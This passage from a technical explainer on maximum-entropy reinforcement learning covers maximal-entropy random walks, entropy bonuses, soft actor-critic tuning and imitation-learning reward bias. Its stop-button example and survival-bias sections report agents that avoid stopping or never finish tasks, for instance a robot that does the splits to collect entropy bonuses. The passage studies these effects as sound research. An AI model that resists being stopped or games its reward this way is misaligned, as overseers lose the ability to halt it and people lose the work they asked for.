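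The entropy rate of the maximal-entropy walk is ln λ. For the line of four nodes this is 0.481, compared with 0.462 for the ordinary walk. Over 100 steps the difference adds up to about 1.9, so the maximal-entropy walk spreads over roughly seven times as many routes. It also spends less time at the two end nodes, 28% compared with 33%.

Dovgal and Offret (2025), in *Maximal entropy random walks and central Markov chains*, describe a version with a limited horizon. The walker moves to each neighbour with a probability equal to the share of all n-step paths from its current node whose first step goes to that neighbour. With a horizon of one step, this is the ordinary random walk. On the line of four nodes, the probability of going inward from node 2 is 1/2 for one step, 2/3 for two, 3/5 for three and 5/8 for four, converging to 0.618. Discounting limits the horizon more gradually. At γ = 0.9,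 the soft Bellman equation gives a probability of 0.610.

If every node has the same number of neighbours, which is the condition for uniformity given earlier in this section, the ordinary and maximal-entropy walks coincide. Burda and colleagues add that the two walks also have equal entropy rates when the walker alternates between nodes with k neighbours and nodes with k′ neighbours. On other networks, as *Merge on workspaces as Hopf algebra Markov chain* (2025) emphasizes, the hopping probabilities at one node depend on the shape of the whole network, so nobody can work them out just by counting the options at that node.

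### A few missing links

Because of this dependence on the whole network, small irregularities can have large effects. Burda and colleagues took a square lattice of 40 × 40 nodes, with opposite edges joined so that every node had four neighbours, and removed a small fraction of its 3,200 links at random. Nodes next to a missing link then had three neighbours. In the long run, an ordinary random walker visits such a node three-quarters as often as a node with four neighbours, wherever the nodes are in the lattice.

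When they removed only 0.1% of the links, about three in all, the maximal-entropy walker was also less likely to be near the gaps. But as they increased the fraction, up to 10%, it came to spend nearly all its time in a nearly circular region that happened to have few or no gaps. They argue that this localization occurs for any fixed fraction of missing links if the lattice is large enough. The favoured region is the largest roughly round area without gaps, and its radius grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the lattice's width.

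The effect is so strong because options multiply along a path. Suppose paths that stay in a clean region have an average of 3.99 options per step and paths elsewhere have 3.95. After 1,000 steps, there are more than 20,000 times as many paths in the clean region. A walker that chooses uniformly among all paths will almost always be on one of these, even though the number of options per step is nearly the same in both places.

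The walker may take a long time to find the best region. Burda and colleagues expect a walker that starts at a random node to settle for a while in a moderately large clean area nearby, then move to a larger one, and so on. A discounted agent should also localize much less. At γ = 0.9 it looks only about ten steps ahead, so a clean region on the far side of the lattice barely affects it.

Localization also depends on the network being finite. In *Maximal Entropy Random Walks in Z*, Duboux, Gerin and Offret (2025) studied an infinite line on which random nodes have loops, which give the walker extra ways to stay put. Earlier numerical work on finite networks had shown the walker concentrating at nodes with loops. On the infinite line, they proved that the walker never settles and travels away at a constant average speed. This speed jumps from zero to a positive value as soon as there are any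 loops, however rare, and in their simulations it was lower when loops were more common. A possible explanation for the drift is that an infinite random line always has a longer loop-rich stretch further on. The infinite line also has more than one maximal-entropy walk, with some drifting left and others right.

### Computing and using these policies

Most large networks have no formula for ψ and λ, so Dovgal and Offret estimate path counts by sampling, using Donald Knuth's method for estimating the number of leaves on a tree.

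Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni (2026), in *A Value-Based Approach to Maximum Entropy Exploration*, also use eigenvectors, but to get an agent with no external reward to visit every state-action pair equally often, so that it gathers data useful for later tasks. Discounting would bias the agent towards what it can reach soon, so they maximize an average per step instead. Their algorithm, EVE, requires knowledge of which states follow and precede each other, and it applies only where an action taken in a given state always has the same result. In a small grid world where falling off a cliff sends the agent back to the start, EVE reached the highest possible entropy of visits in fewer iterations than the methods they compared it with.

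The policy that produced these even visits was "highly non-uniform", because the agent has to steer away from the cliff to see the rest of the grid. Uniform actions, uniform paths and uniform visits are therefore separate goals, and outside very regular environments a policy that achieves one generally misses the others. The maximal-entropy random walker on the damaged lattice is an extreme case, since its paths are as random as possible but it hardly ever visits most of the nodes.

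Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, extended the reward-free soft Bellman equation to agents that can't see everything that matters. The value then depends on both the agent's visible state and its beliefs, so what the agent expects to find can make an action more or less likely. They tested this on a 5 × 5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners, where the agent had to visit a source to learn whether it held food. The entropy-maximizing agent moved back and forth between the sources. Agents based on active inference, a theory in which behaviour serves to reach preferred states and reduce uncertainty, mostly stayed near one of them. Food mattered to the entropy-maximizing agent only because running out of energy would leave it with a single action forever.

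## How episode endings turn indifference into staying or stopping

For an agent that maximizes path entropy, running out of energy is like reaching any other terminal state, because neither reward nor entropy counts afterwards. An extra step with reward c and entropy H adds c + αH to the total, before discounting. The agent does better by prolonging the episode if this sum is positive and by ending it if the sum is negative. With constant reward, the agent is indifferent about when to stop only if the sum is zero.

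### A robot with a stop button

Suppose the robot has two buttons. "Continue" leaves it where it is, and "stop" ends the episode. Neither earns any reward. Stopping has a value of 0, because nothing follows it. Continuing brings the robot back to the same choice one step later, so it has a value of γV, where V is the soft value of facing the choice. The soft Bellman equations then give

V = α ln(1 + exp(γV/α)),

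where the 1 is exp(0), the stop button's share.

With α = 1 and γ = 0.9, the solution is V ≈ 1.80. Continuing is worth 1.62, so the robot stops with probability 1/(1 + exp(1.62)) ≈ 0.165. It presses about six buttons per episode on average, compared with two if it tossed a coin. At γ = 0.99 the probability of stopping falls to about 0.033, or one press in thirty, and it approaches zero as γ approaches 1. As before, α doesn't affect these probabilities when the reward is zero.

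A one-step entropy bonus gives a probability of 0.5, because it takes no account of the choices that stopping would rule out.

More ways of continuing make the robot much less likely to stop. Adding a second continue button that does the same thing as the first lowers the probability of stopping at γ = 0.9 from 16.5% to 0.1%. With eight continue buttons, the probability is about one in a billion. A robot that chose uniformly would press stop a third of the time with two continue buttons and a ninth of the time with eight.

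Now let every press earn a reward c, including the last one. With the original two buttons, the robot is equally likely to continue and to stop when V = 0, which happens at

c = −α ln 2 ≈ −0.69α.

At that point, the entropy bonus from choosing evenly between the buttons exactly cancels the negative reward for the step. With α = 1 and γ = 0.9, the robot stops 42% of the time at c = −0.5 and 61% of the time at c = −1. At c = 1 it stops about once in 8,000 presses. If every state has n actions, the balance point is −α ln n, so an agent with more options will accept a more negative reward per step before it prefers to stop.

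Without discounting, the rule from the previous section that a path's probability is proportional to exp(total reward/α) gives the same balance point. There is one path for each episode length, and an episode of L presses earns cL. If c is negative, each extra press multiplies the path's probability by exp(c/α), so the robot stops with probability 1 − exp(c/α) at every press, which is one half when c = −α ln 2. If c is zero or positive, longer paths are at least as likely as shorter ones. Since there are infinitely many lengths, the probabilities can't add up to 1, and no best policy exists because the robot can always do better by stopping more rarely.

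A one-step bonus gives an even split only at c = 0. At any other value of c, future reward makes one button better than the other, and the bonus only weakens the preference for it.

### Constant rewards in imitation learning

The clearest experiments on constant rewards come from imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy an expert from recorded examples. Generative adversarial imitation learning, a widely used method, also trains a discriminator network to tell the expert's actions from the agent's. Its output D is the estimated probability that an action came from the expert, and the agent gets more reward when D is higher. Two common reward formulas are −ln(1 − D), which is never negative, and ln D, which is never positive. If the discriminator has learned nothing and outputs 0.5 for every action, the agent gets a constant reward of +0.69 under the first formula and −0.69 under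 the second.

In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) froze a discriminator at 0.5 and used the positive formula to train Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. The robot had no expert examples and earned the same reward for every action, yet it scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score, and did better than a policy trained directly to copy the expert's recorded actions. Much of that score may have come from standing still, since Hopper's own scoring includes a bonus for each step the robot stays up. Still, a constant positive reward should teach the robot to stay up, because falling ends the episode and stops the reward.

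Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, tried both constants on five small grid worlds where finishing the task ends the episode. They trained three agents for each combination and tested each on 20 episodes.

| Task | What ends the episode | Success at +0.69 per step | Success at −0.69 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
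| Empty | Reaching the goal | 0% | 100% |
| DoorKey | Reaching a goal behind a locked door | 0% | 25% |
| GoToDoor | Opening any of four doors; only the red one counts as success | 0% | 38% |
| RedBlueDoors | Opening the blue door; success requires opening the red one first | 0% | 0% |
| DistShift | Reaching the goal or touching lava | 0% | 65% |

With the positive constant, no agent finished any task, because finishing would have ended the reward. Jena and colleagues call this survival bias. The negative constant produced the opposite, a termination bias, which looks like competence when completing the task is the only way to end the episode. In RedBlueDoors, the quickest way to end the episode skips the red door, and the agents never succeeded. In GoToDoor, according to Jena and colleagues, the agent goes to the nearest door, which is red a quarter of the time. The low figure for DoorKey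 probably has a different cause. The agent has to find a key and open a door before it can end the episode, and a penalty on every step doesn't help it learn how.

Training the discriminator did not remove survival bias. With the positive formula, the agents succeeded in 3% of episodes in Empty and in none elsewhere, and their episodes ran to the time limit. Jena and colleagues explain this with an idealized discriminator that gives a reward of R for each expert action and 0 for anything else. An agent can copy the expert until just before the last step and then alternate between a wrong action and a right one forever. However long the task is, this loop earns at least as much discounted reward as finishing when γ is 0.618 or more, and most designers set γ well above that.

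Kostrikov and colleagues trace both biases to the zero reward that algorithms implicitly assign after an episode ends. They fix this by having the discriminator learn a reward for the terminal state too, and crediting the agent with that reward at every step after the episode ends. If the reward were the same constant c before and after the end, the total would be c/(1 − γ) whenever the agent stopped, so the agent would be indifferent again. They tested the fix on a simulated robot arm that had to reach or push blocks quickly. With 600 human demonstrations and the positive formula, the arm failed completely without the fix, while their full method learned the tasks quickly.

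The remedy works less well where an episode can end in several ways, because all the endings share one learned reward. In tests by Jena and colleagues, agents trained with it succeeded in 26% of GoToDoor episodes. They proposed the reward ln D − ln(1 − D) instead, which can be positive or negative. Agents trained with this reward succeeded in 91% to 100% of episodes on all five tasks. The reward is zero at D = 0.5, so an untrained discriminator gives the agent no reason to stay or to leave. But this balance may not last, because Kostrikov and colleagues point out that a discriminator easily recognizes the agent's clumsy actions early in training, which makes most rewards of this form negative and teaches the agent to end episodes early. That matters most in tasks like Hopper, where the agent is supposed to survive, and Jena and colleagues tested no such tasks.

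### When entropy pays for the extra steps

Path entropy can create survival bias even if the task penalizes every step. Yu and colleagues, who call the effect "reward inflation", demonstrated it on a chain of five nodes. The agent starts at the left end, receives a reward of −0.05 per step and can end the episode only by reaching the right end. Its action is a number between −1 and 1, and it moves right if that number is at least 0.8 and left otherwise.

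A uniform choice over this range has an entropy of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. With α fixed at 0.2, the agent receives an entropy bonus of about 0.14 per step at the start of training, for a net gain of about 0.09. Staying continues to bring a net gain until the entropy falls below 0.25. Over nine runs with different random seeds, soft actor-critic made hardly any progress, and its estimates of future value kept rising. When the algorithm adjusted α automatically, it eventually reached the end every time, but it took longer than versions without the problem.

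A second obstacle in the chain is that the agent has to keep its action within an interval of length 0.2 to move right reliably, which limits its entropy to ln 0.2 ≈ −1.61. At α = 0.2, this lowers the reward by about 0.32 per step, far more than the task's own penalty. The agent loses entropy both on the way to the exit and after it. The results suggest that the ending mattered more, because one of the successful versions, described below, kept these differences in entropy and removed only the average entropy.

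Yu and colleagues also ran the chain as an endless task, in which the agent could stay at the right-hand node without ending the episode. Soft actor-critic then did as well as the alternatives. This fits their explanation, but they used only the automatically adjusted α here, so we don't know how a fixed α of 0.2 would have done.

Their more realistic example is a simulated two-legged robot that received a reward of 300 for walking to a distant point and a penalty of 100 for falling, which also ended the episode. With α starting at 1, soft actor-critic learned to do the splits and stay there, collecting entropy bonuses. After about a million training steps, most episodes lasted until the time limit of 1,600 steps. The bonuses had largely faded by 1.2 million steps, but the robot was still doing the splits at 2 million, so behavior learned from an entropy bonus can persist after the bonus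 has mostly gone.

The reward was not constant in this task, and the penalty for falling also favored staying down safely. But the robot soon stopped doing the splits under versions of the algorithm that had the same penalty without the inflated rewards.

Entropy can also influence which ending an agent chooses. In a toy task from *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, the agent first moves to one of two intermediate states. From the good state, only a narrow range of actions leads to a positive reward. From the bad state, every action leads to a negative reward, so the agent can act randomly without changing the outcome. This randomness raises the bad state's soft value and biases soft actor-critic towards it, while PPO learns to go to the good state. Soft actor-critic gives up reward here because the good ending requires precise actions, not because of the number of steps.

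### When entropy is negative

With a finite list of actions, entropy is never below zero, so path entropy can only favour longer episodes or have no effect. With continuous actions, entropy can be negative, which favours shorter episodes. If a motor's command must lie in an interval of length one half, every step subtracts at least 0.69α from the agent's objective, so with zero reward the agent does best to end the episode quickly. Yu and colleagues note that such an agent tends to stop early even when the task calls for staying alive.

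The sign of the entropy can also change during training. An agent whose actions range over an interval of length 2 starts with positive entropy, but its entropy may fall below zero as its policy becomes more precise. The agent could therefore prolong episodes early in training and cut them short later, if α is still large enough to matter.

### Removing the incentive

Yu and colleagues tested two changes to soft actor-critic. SACLite, mentioned earlier, uses entropy only in the policy update. SACZero keeps entropy in the return but subtracts its running average, so a typical step earns no entropy reward. Both solved the five-node chain. Both also restore the even split at zero reward for the robot with the stop button. SACLite does so because it leaves out future entropy, and SACZero because subtracting an average of α ln 2 has the same effect as a penalty of that size on each step.

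SACZero differs from SACLite when some states allow more randomness than others, because SACZero still rewards the agent for reaching the states that allow more. On a harder version of the walking task, with pits, stairs and other obstacles, SACZero did worse than SACLite. Including entropy in the return therefore hurt performance on that task even without the incentive to prolong episodes.

*Maximum Entropy Softmax Policy Gradient via Entropy Advantage Estimation* (Choe and Kim, 2025) proposes a method, EAPO, that keeps path entropy but lets the agent discount future entropy more heavily than future reward, by estimating the two separately. With k actions per step, the entropy from staying forever is worth at most 10α ln k at an entropy discount factor of 0.9, compared with 100α ln k at 0.99.

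One experiment used an empty grid where the shortest route to the goal takes 10 steps. The first version added entropy directly to the reward, as the basic method does. With an entropy weight of 0.002, the agent acted almost deterministically and needed 10.0 steps on average. At 0.003 it needed 148, and at 0.004 it needed 206. At these slightly higher weights the agent wandered, as one would expect if the value of an extra step had changed from negative to positive.

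EAPO with an entropy discount of 0.9 needed between 10.1 and 11.8 steps at the same three weights. With a discount of 0.99, it did well at the two smaller weights but took 252 steps at 0.004, even longer than the basic method. So estimating entropy separately was not enough, and the agent also had to discount it more heavily. Heavier discounting reduces the incentive to stay but doesn't remove it, so a large enough weight should make the agent wander again.

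Choe and Kim also compared EAPO with PPO on 16 video games, testing the agents on levels they had not trained on. EAPO with an entropy discount of 0.8 had an average normalized score of 0.54, compared with 0.42 for PPO with an ordinary one-step bonus and 0.11 for a version of soft actor-critic for finite action lists. Soft actor-critic did reasonably well only in games where longer episodes tend to bring higher scores, such as BigFish, and failed in games where a player can continue indefinitely without earning anything, such as Plunder. Choe and Kim attribute this pattern to reward inflation, though the algorithm was also generally unstable.

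These results are more favourable to path entropy than those of Yu and colleagues, who recommended dropping it from the return. The kind of task may explain part of the difference. Yu and colleagues worked with continuous control, and Choe and Kim also found only modest gains on comparable robot tasks.

### Surviving with no reward at all

In the experiments so far, prolonged episodes were a fault because the agent had a task to finish. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave their agents no task. One agent lived in a grid of four connected rooms, each five squares by five with food in one corner. It could move in eight directions or stay put. Every step used one unit of energy, visiting food restored some, and the agent could store at most 100 units. At zero energy it could never act again, so that state had a value of zero.

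The agent's only objective was the entropy of its present and future actions, with γ = 0.99. The researchers calculated its best policy exactly, so neural network errors don't affect the results. They compared this agent with a random walker and an agent rewarded for staying alive. Each run lasted up to 50,000 steps.

The random walker starved before it saw much of the grid. The entropy-maximizing agent kept itself fed and visited all four rooms, and it reached every square unless the food provided very little energy. It moved unpredictably when it had plenty of energy. When its energy was low, it headed for food with little or no randomness, and on some squares its policy allowed only one action.

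The example with eight continue buttons explains this change. When starvation is far off, most moves leave the agent with similar futures, so it spreads its probability across them. Near starvation, one move may preserve thousands of future choices and the others none, so softmax makes the agent almost certain to choose that move. If surviving is worth 22α more than starving, the probability of a fatal move is less than one in a billion.

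The agent rewarded for survival received 1 for each step it lived and 0 when it died. This constant reward with a terminal state makes the agent avoid death but leaves it indifferent between all the ways of staying alive. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues broke these ties with a tiny extra reward for reaching food, a hundred-thousandth of the survival reward. They also made the agent act randomly 45% of the time, a level at which it survived as long as the entropy-maximizing agent. The survival-rewarded agent spent most of its time around one food source. This contrast with the entropy-maximizing agent is partly due to the tie-breaker, and a different tie-breaker might have sent the agent elsewhere.

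The researchers found similar differences in a game of cat and mouse. Both kinds of mouse learned to lead the cat around an obstacle and then run for the food. The entropy-maximizing mouse circled clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, whereas the mouse rewarded for survival went clockwise 90% of the time.

Soft actor-critic can also learn this behaviour without an exact model of the environment. The researchers trained it with zero reward on a simulated four-legged robot whose episode ended if its torso touched the ground or rose too high. The robot learned to stabilize itself and walk, and sometimes jumped or spun. When they added a food source and the risk of starvation, the robot went straight to the food and only then began to wander.

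These experiments show that an agent can persist, find food and avoid danger even though nobody rewards it for this. An observer who saw the four-legged robot keep its balance could not conclude that its designers had rewarded balance. But "no reward" here means no reward from the environment. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* writes the same objective as an explicit reward function that gives the agent more reward for less probable actions. The average reward for each step the agent is alive equals the entropy of its action distribution, and the reward is zero once it is dead.

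Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues say that their framework "implicitly incorporates a survival instinct". The phrase describes the behaviour well, but they acknowledge that the agent values survival only as a means of having more choices. An agent confined forever to a room with only one possible action would have no reason to prefer life to death, because both would have a value of zero.

Another of their experiments shows that rewarding entropy can shorten survival. An agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart, and in one half of the track its pushes sometimes failed at random. When the researchers also rewarded the entropy of what happened after each action, the agent spent more time in the unreliable half, which an agent with a basic drive to survive should have avoided. With some settings, the extra time there shortened its life considerably.

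The agent's apparent survival instinct also depends on where the designer sets the objective's zero point. If each step alive carried a penalty slightly larger than the maximum entropy bonus, the same agent would do best to die quickly. If the objective measures entropy relative to a uniform policy, the agent moves at random and does nothing to avoid death.

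## Uniform over what: action lists, units and reference policies

An agent that moves at random gives equal probability to every action on a list its designer wrote. Suppose the robot in the hall has three commands: turn left 90 degrees, turn right 90 degrees, and turn left 270 degrees. The last two take it through the right-hand door to the workshop, so a uniform policy over the three commands sends it there two thirds of the time. If the designer deletes the 270-degree command, the share falls to one half, although the building and the rewards are the same.

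Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, use an example with the same structure to argue that designers should reward the entropy of the next state instead of the entropy of the action. The usual bonus for taking action a is −ln π(a). When each action has a definite result, they replace π(a) with the total probability of all actions that lead to the same next state. Under the uniform policy, each command for the right-hand door then gets a bonus of −ln(2/3) ≈ 0.41, and the command for the left-hand door gets −ln(1/3) ≈ 1.10. Training moves probability to the left-hand door until each door has probability 1/2. The bonus doesn't affect how the robot divides the right-hand half between its two commands, so those commands remain tied.

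The agent has to discover which actions are duplicates. Baram and colleagues train a network to predict which action the agent took from the states before and after a move. If several actions remain plausible, the algorithm treats them as the same.

This change also removes the robot's preference for the workshop. All four levers lead back to the hall, so the state after the workshop is as predictable as the state after the closet, and the robot chooses the doors equally often. But if the designer's description of the hall includes which lever the robot pulled last, the four levers lead to four different states and the preference returns. The result now depends on how the designer describes the states instead of how the designer lists the actions.

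### Units and coordinates

Continuous actions can't be listed and counted, so whether a policy is uniform over them depends on the units used to measure them. Suppose a robot must cross a 6-metre corridor at a speed between 1 and 3 metres per second. If it picks its speed uniformly, it takes less than 3 seconds half the time. If it picks its crossing time uniformly, between 2 and 6 seconds, it takes less than 3 seconds only a quarter of the time. Each policy is uniform in its own units, and a constant reward gives no reason to prefer either.

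Changing coordinates from u to a = f(u) adds the average of ln|f′(u)| to the entropy. If the change only rescales the action, as from metres to centimetres, this average is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy a one-step bonus favours.

With path entropy, however, the agent collects the constant at every step, which matters if it can end the episode. If an action is a distance of up to half a metre, its maximum entropy is ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69 in metres and ln 50 ≈ 3.91 in centimetres. At zero reward, the agent does best to end the episode quickly if distance is in metres and to prolong it if distance is in centimetres.

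Nonlinear changes of coordinates affect even a one-step bonus. Many PPO agents draw a number from a normal distribution and then squash it into the permitted range, often with tanh. If the designer measures entropy before the squashing, a wider distribution always earns a larger bonus. Under a constant reward, the distribution therefore keeps widening, and the squashed actions pile up at the two limits. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, about 88% of actions fall in the outermost 5% of the range at either end, compared with 10% under a uniform policy. Entropy measured after the squashing is highest when the final actions are evenly spread, so it does not reward piling up at the limits.

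*Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the difference on a simulated walking task with 80 muscles, using three training runs for each design. The share of muscle commands within 5% of a limit was 71% with entropy measured before the squashing, 19% with entropy measured after it, and 30% with no entropy bonus. The agents were rewarded for walking, so they were not indifferent, but the three designs differed only in the entropy term. Soft actor-critic measures entropy after the squashing. According to He and colleagues, PPO implementations commonly but not always measure it before.

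### Measuring entropy relative to a reference policy

Designers can also state which policy the agent should fall back on. They choose a reference policy π_ref and penalize the agent for departing from it, so that it maximizes

Σ π(a)r(a) − β Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)).

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two policies are the same and positive otherwise, and β is the weight of the penalty. The argument used earlier for the entropy bonus works here too and gives

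π(a) = π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Σ π_ref(b) exp(r(b)/β).

If every reward is c, the factor exp(c/β) cancels and π = π_ref. A robot whose reference policy goes right 80% of the time will still go right exactly 80% of the time, for any constant c and any positive β. If the reward for the left-hand door is 0.1 higher and β is 0.1, the robot goes right about 60% of the time. An action with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability whatever its reward.

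Cohen, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Entropy Diverse Exploration*, note that a uniform reference policy gives the ordinary entropy objective up to a constant, the logarithm of the number of actions. If states offer different numbers of actions, this term varies between states, so the two objectives can lead to different behaviour.

With several decisions in a row, the soft value becomes

V(s) = β ln Σ π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/β).

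At zero reward, V = 0 in every state solves this equation, because the reference probabilities add up to 1. All actions then have the same value, so the agent follows the reference policy everywhere. This holds even if some states have more actions than others and some actions end the episode. The lowest possible total penalty is zero, and the agent achieves it only by following the reference in every state it reaches. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best policy is unique for every positive β, including with continuous states and actions.

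A nonzero constant reward doesn't change this result in a task that never ends, but it does if the agent can end the episode. For example, suppose the reference policy presses the robot's "continue" and "stop" buttons half the time each. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the robot stops with probability 50% if each press earns a reward of 0, 4% if it earns 1, and 79% if it earns −1.

The agent can also depart from the reference when two options have equally good best outcomes but one requires more precision. Suppose a robot chooses between two rooms, and the episode ends after one action in either. The left-hand room gives a reward of 1 whatever the robot does, while in the right-hand room only one of four levers gives 1 and the rest give nothing. If the reference is uniform, always pulling the rewarded lever incurs a penalty of β ln 4. Without discounting, the robot's probability of going left approaches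 80% as β shrinks. The penalty shrinks too, but the policy divides it by β, so its effect on the choice remains. Jhaveri and colleagues remove this effect by calculating the values with a much smaller weight than the policy uses. As both weights approach zero, the agent follows the reference policy restricted to the best actions, which here means choosing the rooms equally often.

### Why only absolute entropy attracts the agent to more options

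Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared absolute entropy with entropy relative to a uniform reference, for agents with no external reward. With absolute entropy, an agent earns up to ln k each time it visits a state with k equally good actions. With relative entropy, it earns H − ln k, where H is its policy's entropy in that state, so it never earns more than zero. Under the relative measure, the robot can earn 1.39 − 1.39 = 0 in the workshop and 0 in the closet, so it has no reason to favour either door.

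Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues chose absolute entropy because they wanted agents to seek out states with many options. In their equation for the soft value, every available action has a weight of 1, so the weights in a state add up to the number of available actions. The version with relative entropy replaces these weights with the reference probabilities, which always add up to 1.

With relative entropy, the designer still influences the robot's behavior by choosing the reference policy. If the reference is uniform over the three turning commands, the robot still goes right two thirds of the time. The designer can correct this by giving the two redundant commands a reference probability of one quarter each. Relative entropy doesn't depend on the units or coordinates, provided the designer converts the reference along with the policy. The conversion multiplies both probability densities by the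 same factor, which cancels in π/π_ref.

### Dividing by the number of actions

Mohammadpour and colleagues proposed a compromise called a decoupled regularizer. In each state, they divide the entropy weight α by the logarithm of the number of actions, so the entropy bonus is at most α however many actions the state has.

In their earlier example of a direct route and a route through a state with n actions, ordinary path entropy gave the direct route a probability of 1/(n + 1). With the decoupled version, the state with n actions has a soft value of (α/ln n) × ln n = α. The first state has two actions, so its effective weight is α/ln 2, and the odds for the longer route are exp(α ln 2/α) = 2. The agent therefore takes the direct route with probability 1/3 for any n of at least 2, which means it still prefers having a choice to having none, but the number of options no longer affects that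 preference.

The table compares the designs at zero reward with γ = 0.9.

| What the designer rewards | Robot takes the door to the workshop | Robot stops, one continue button | Robot stops, two identical continue buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step entropy | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| Path entropy | 78% | 16.5% | 0.1% |
| Decoupled path entropy | 65% | 16.5% | 0.1% |
| Path entropy of next states | 50% | 16.5% | 16.5% |
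| Path entropy relative to a uniform reference | 50% | 50% | 33% |

Decoupling makes no difference to the stop button because the robot has the same number of buttons at every step. Dividing by the same logarithm everywhere only rescales α, which has no effect when every reward is zero.

When the reward is nonzero, that rescaling can determine whether the agent ever finishes. Mohammadpour and colleagues tested an agent on grids with different numbers of dimensions. The agent could move either way along each dimension and received −1 per step until it reached the far corner. With α = 0.4, the ordinary agent took extremely long to finish in more than six dimensions. The balance point from the previous section explains this threshold. The largest entropy bonus per step is 0.4 × ln 12 ≈ 0.99 in six dimensions and 0.4 × ln 14 ≈ 1.06 in seven, where it first exceeds the penalty. The decoupled version's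 bonus never exceeds 0.4.

### Automatic tuning under constant reward

So far the entropy weight has been fixed, but soft actor-critic usually adjusts it during training. Haarnoja and colleagues ask the agent to maximize reward while keeping its average entropy at or above a target H̄. The algorithm then adjusts α to reduce

J(α) = α(H − H̄),

where H is the policy's current average entropy. If H is below the target, α rises and makes the policy more random. If H is above it, α falls. For an action with d dimensions the usual target is −d, which Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Entropy*, still describe as the common default.

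Haarnoja and colleagues expected the policy's entropy to settle at the target because the policy that earns the most reward is normally deterministic. With constant reward, nothing pushes the entropy down. If each of the action's d dimensions ranges from −1 to 1, the uniform policy has an entropy of d ln 2 ≈ 0.69d, which is 1.69d above the target of −d. The algorithm keeps lowering α as long as the entropy stays above the target.

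α can fall quickly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that implementations often adjust ln α instead of α. Adam, a common optimizer, changes ln α by roughly the learning rate at each update when the gradient keeps the same sign. At a learning rate of 0.0003, α would then fall to about 5% of its starting value after 10,000 updates and to less than a millionth after 50,000.

This would be harmless if the learned values were exact, but a smaller α gives errors in those values more influence on the policy. Jhaveri and colleagues give an upper limit on how far an error can shift the policy. For small errors, that limit is proportional to the error divided by α.

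α stops falling once errors have concentrated the policy enough to bring its entropy down to −d. In one dimension, a policy with entropy −1 is about as concentrated as a uniform choice over 18% of the range. For an arm with six joints, the equivalent share is about 1 in 26,000 of all possible actions. An agent with constant reward could therefore end up repeating nearly the same arbitrary movement, even though the rule is meant to preserve randomness. If the critic's errors shrink faster than α does, the policy stays close to uniform instead.

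This is a derivation, and the available measurements support parts of it, but they come from tasks where reward was not constant. In *Target Entropy Annealing for Discrete Soft Actor-Critic*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on the video game Ms. Pac-Man with nine actions and a target entropy of 0.022. The policy's entropy levelled off at about 0.1, and α fell exponentially. They explain that some actions have nearly the same effect, so the agent has little reason, based on reward, to prefer one of them. Value errors did not bring the entropy all the way down to the target, although 0.1 is less than 5% of the maximum. By contrast, *Meta-SAC* (2020) reports that ln α in standard soft actor-critic soon levelled off in its tests with informative rewards.

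Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, provide evidence about the role of the learned values. Their simulated two-jointed arm received a reward of 100 for reaching a goal and zero otherwise, so it could go a long time without reward. When they stopped resetting the arm to its starting position every 50 steps, it often stayed still for long periods.

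To find the cause of the poor exploration, they trained the policy on the values alone and on entropy alone. With fixed random values and no entropy term, the arm stopped reaching goals in the second half of the run, but it kept reaching them when they drew new random values at every step. With entropy alone, it also kept reaching goals at every entropy target they tried, from −2 to 1.34. They concluded that the entropy term did not cause the poor exploration, and attributed it to the agent committing too strongly to actions with high estimated values.

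One of their remedies would also stop α from collapsing under constant reward. Whenever average reward fails to rise from one 100-step period to the next, the algorithm pauses the tuning and uses a fixed α (0.02 worked well). A constant reward never rises, so α would stay at the fixed value once the algorithm had two periods to compare. The remedy restored performance in simulation and also worked in a single run with a real robot arm.

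Other researchers have found that automatic tuning can make policies too predictable. *Mastering Visual Continuous Control* (2021) reports that it sometimes made entropy collapse early on tasks where rewards are hard to find. *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) found a similar collapse in video games and fixed it by removing entropy from the critic. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) lowers the entropy target for continuous actions from −d to −1.9d during training, which can make policies even more predictable.

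### Targets the agent cannot reach

If even the uniform policy has less entropy than the target, the entropy weight α rises without limit. Mohammadpour and colleagues give the example of a single action between −0.005 and 0.005, whose maximum entropy is ln 0.01 ≈ −4.6, well below the usual target of −1. In their tests on simulated control tasks, an unreachable target led to very high entropy weights, and the agents failed to learn.

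When reward is constant, a large α pushes the policy towards uniform without reducing the reward. Training may still be unstable, because with path entropy the values the critic must learn grow with α.

The choice of units can determine whether α rises or falls. If the action in this example is a distance in metres, expressing it in millimetres gives a range of length 10 and a maximum entropy of 2.3. The policy can then easily exceed the target of −1, so under constant reward α falls towards zero instead of rising without limit, even though the robot and its task are the same.

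Mohammadpour and colleagues therefore set the target a fraction of the way from the lowest reasonable entropy to the highest, and recommend 0.77 by default. For actions between −1 and 1 this gives about −1.06 per dimension, close to the usual target, and it adjusts automatically for other ranges. The target is always reachable if every state has the same range of actions. But it is always below the entropy of the uniform policy, so α still falls under constant reward.

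## What an entropy bonus does to a language model in training

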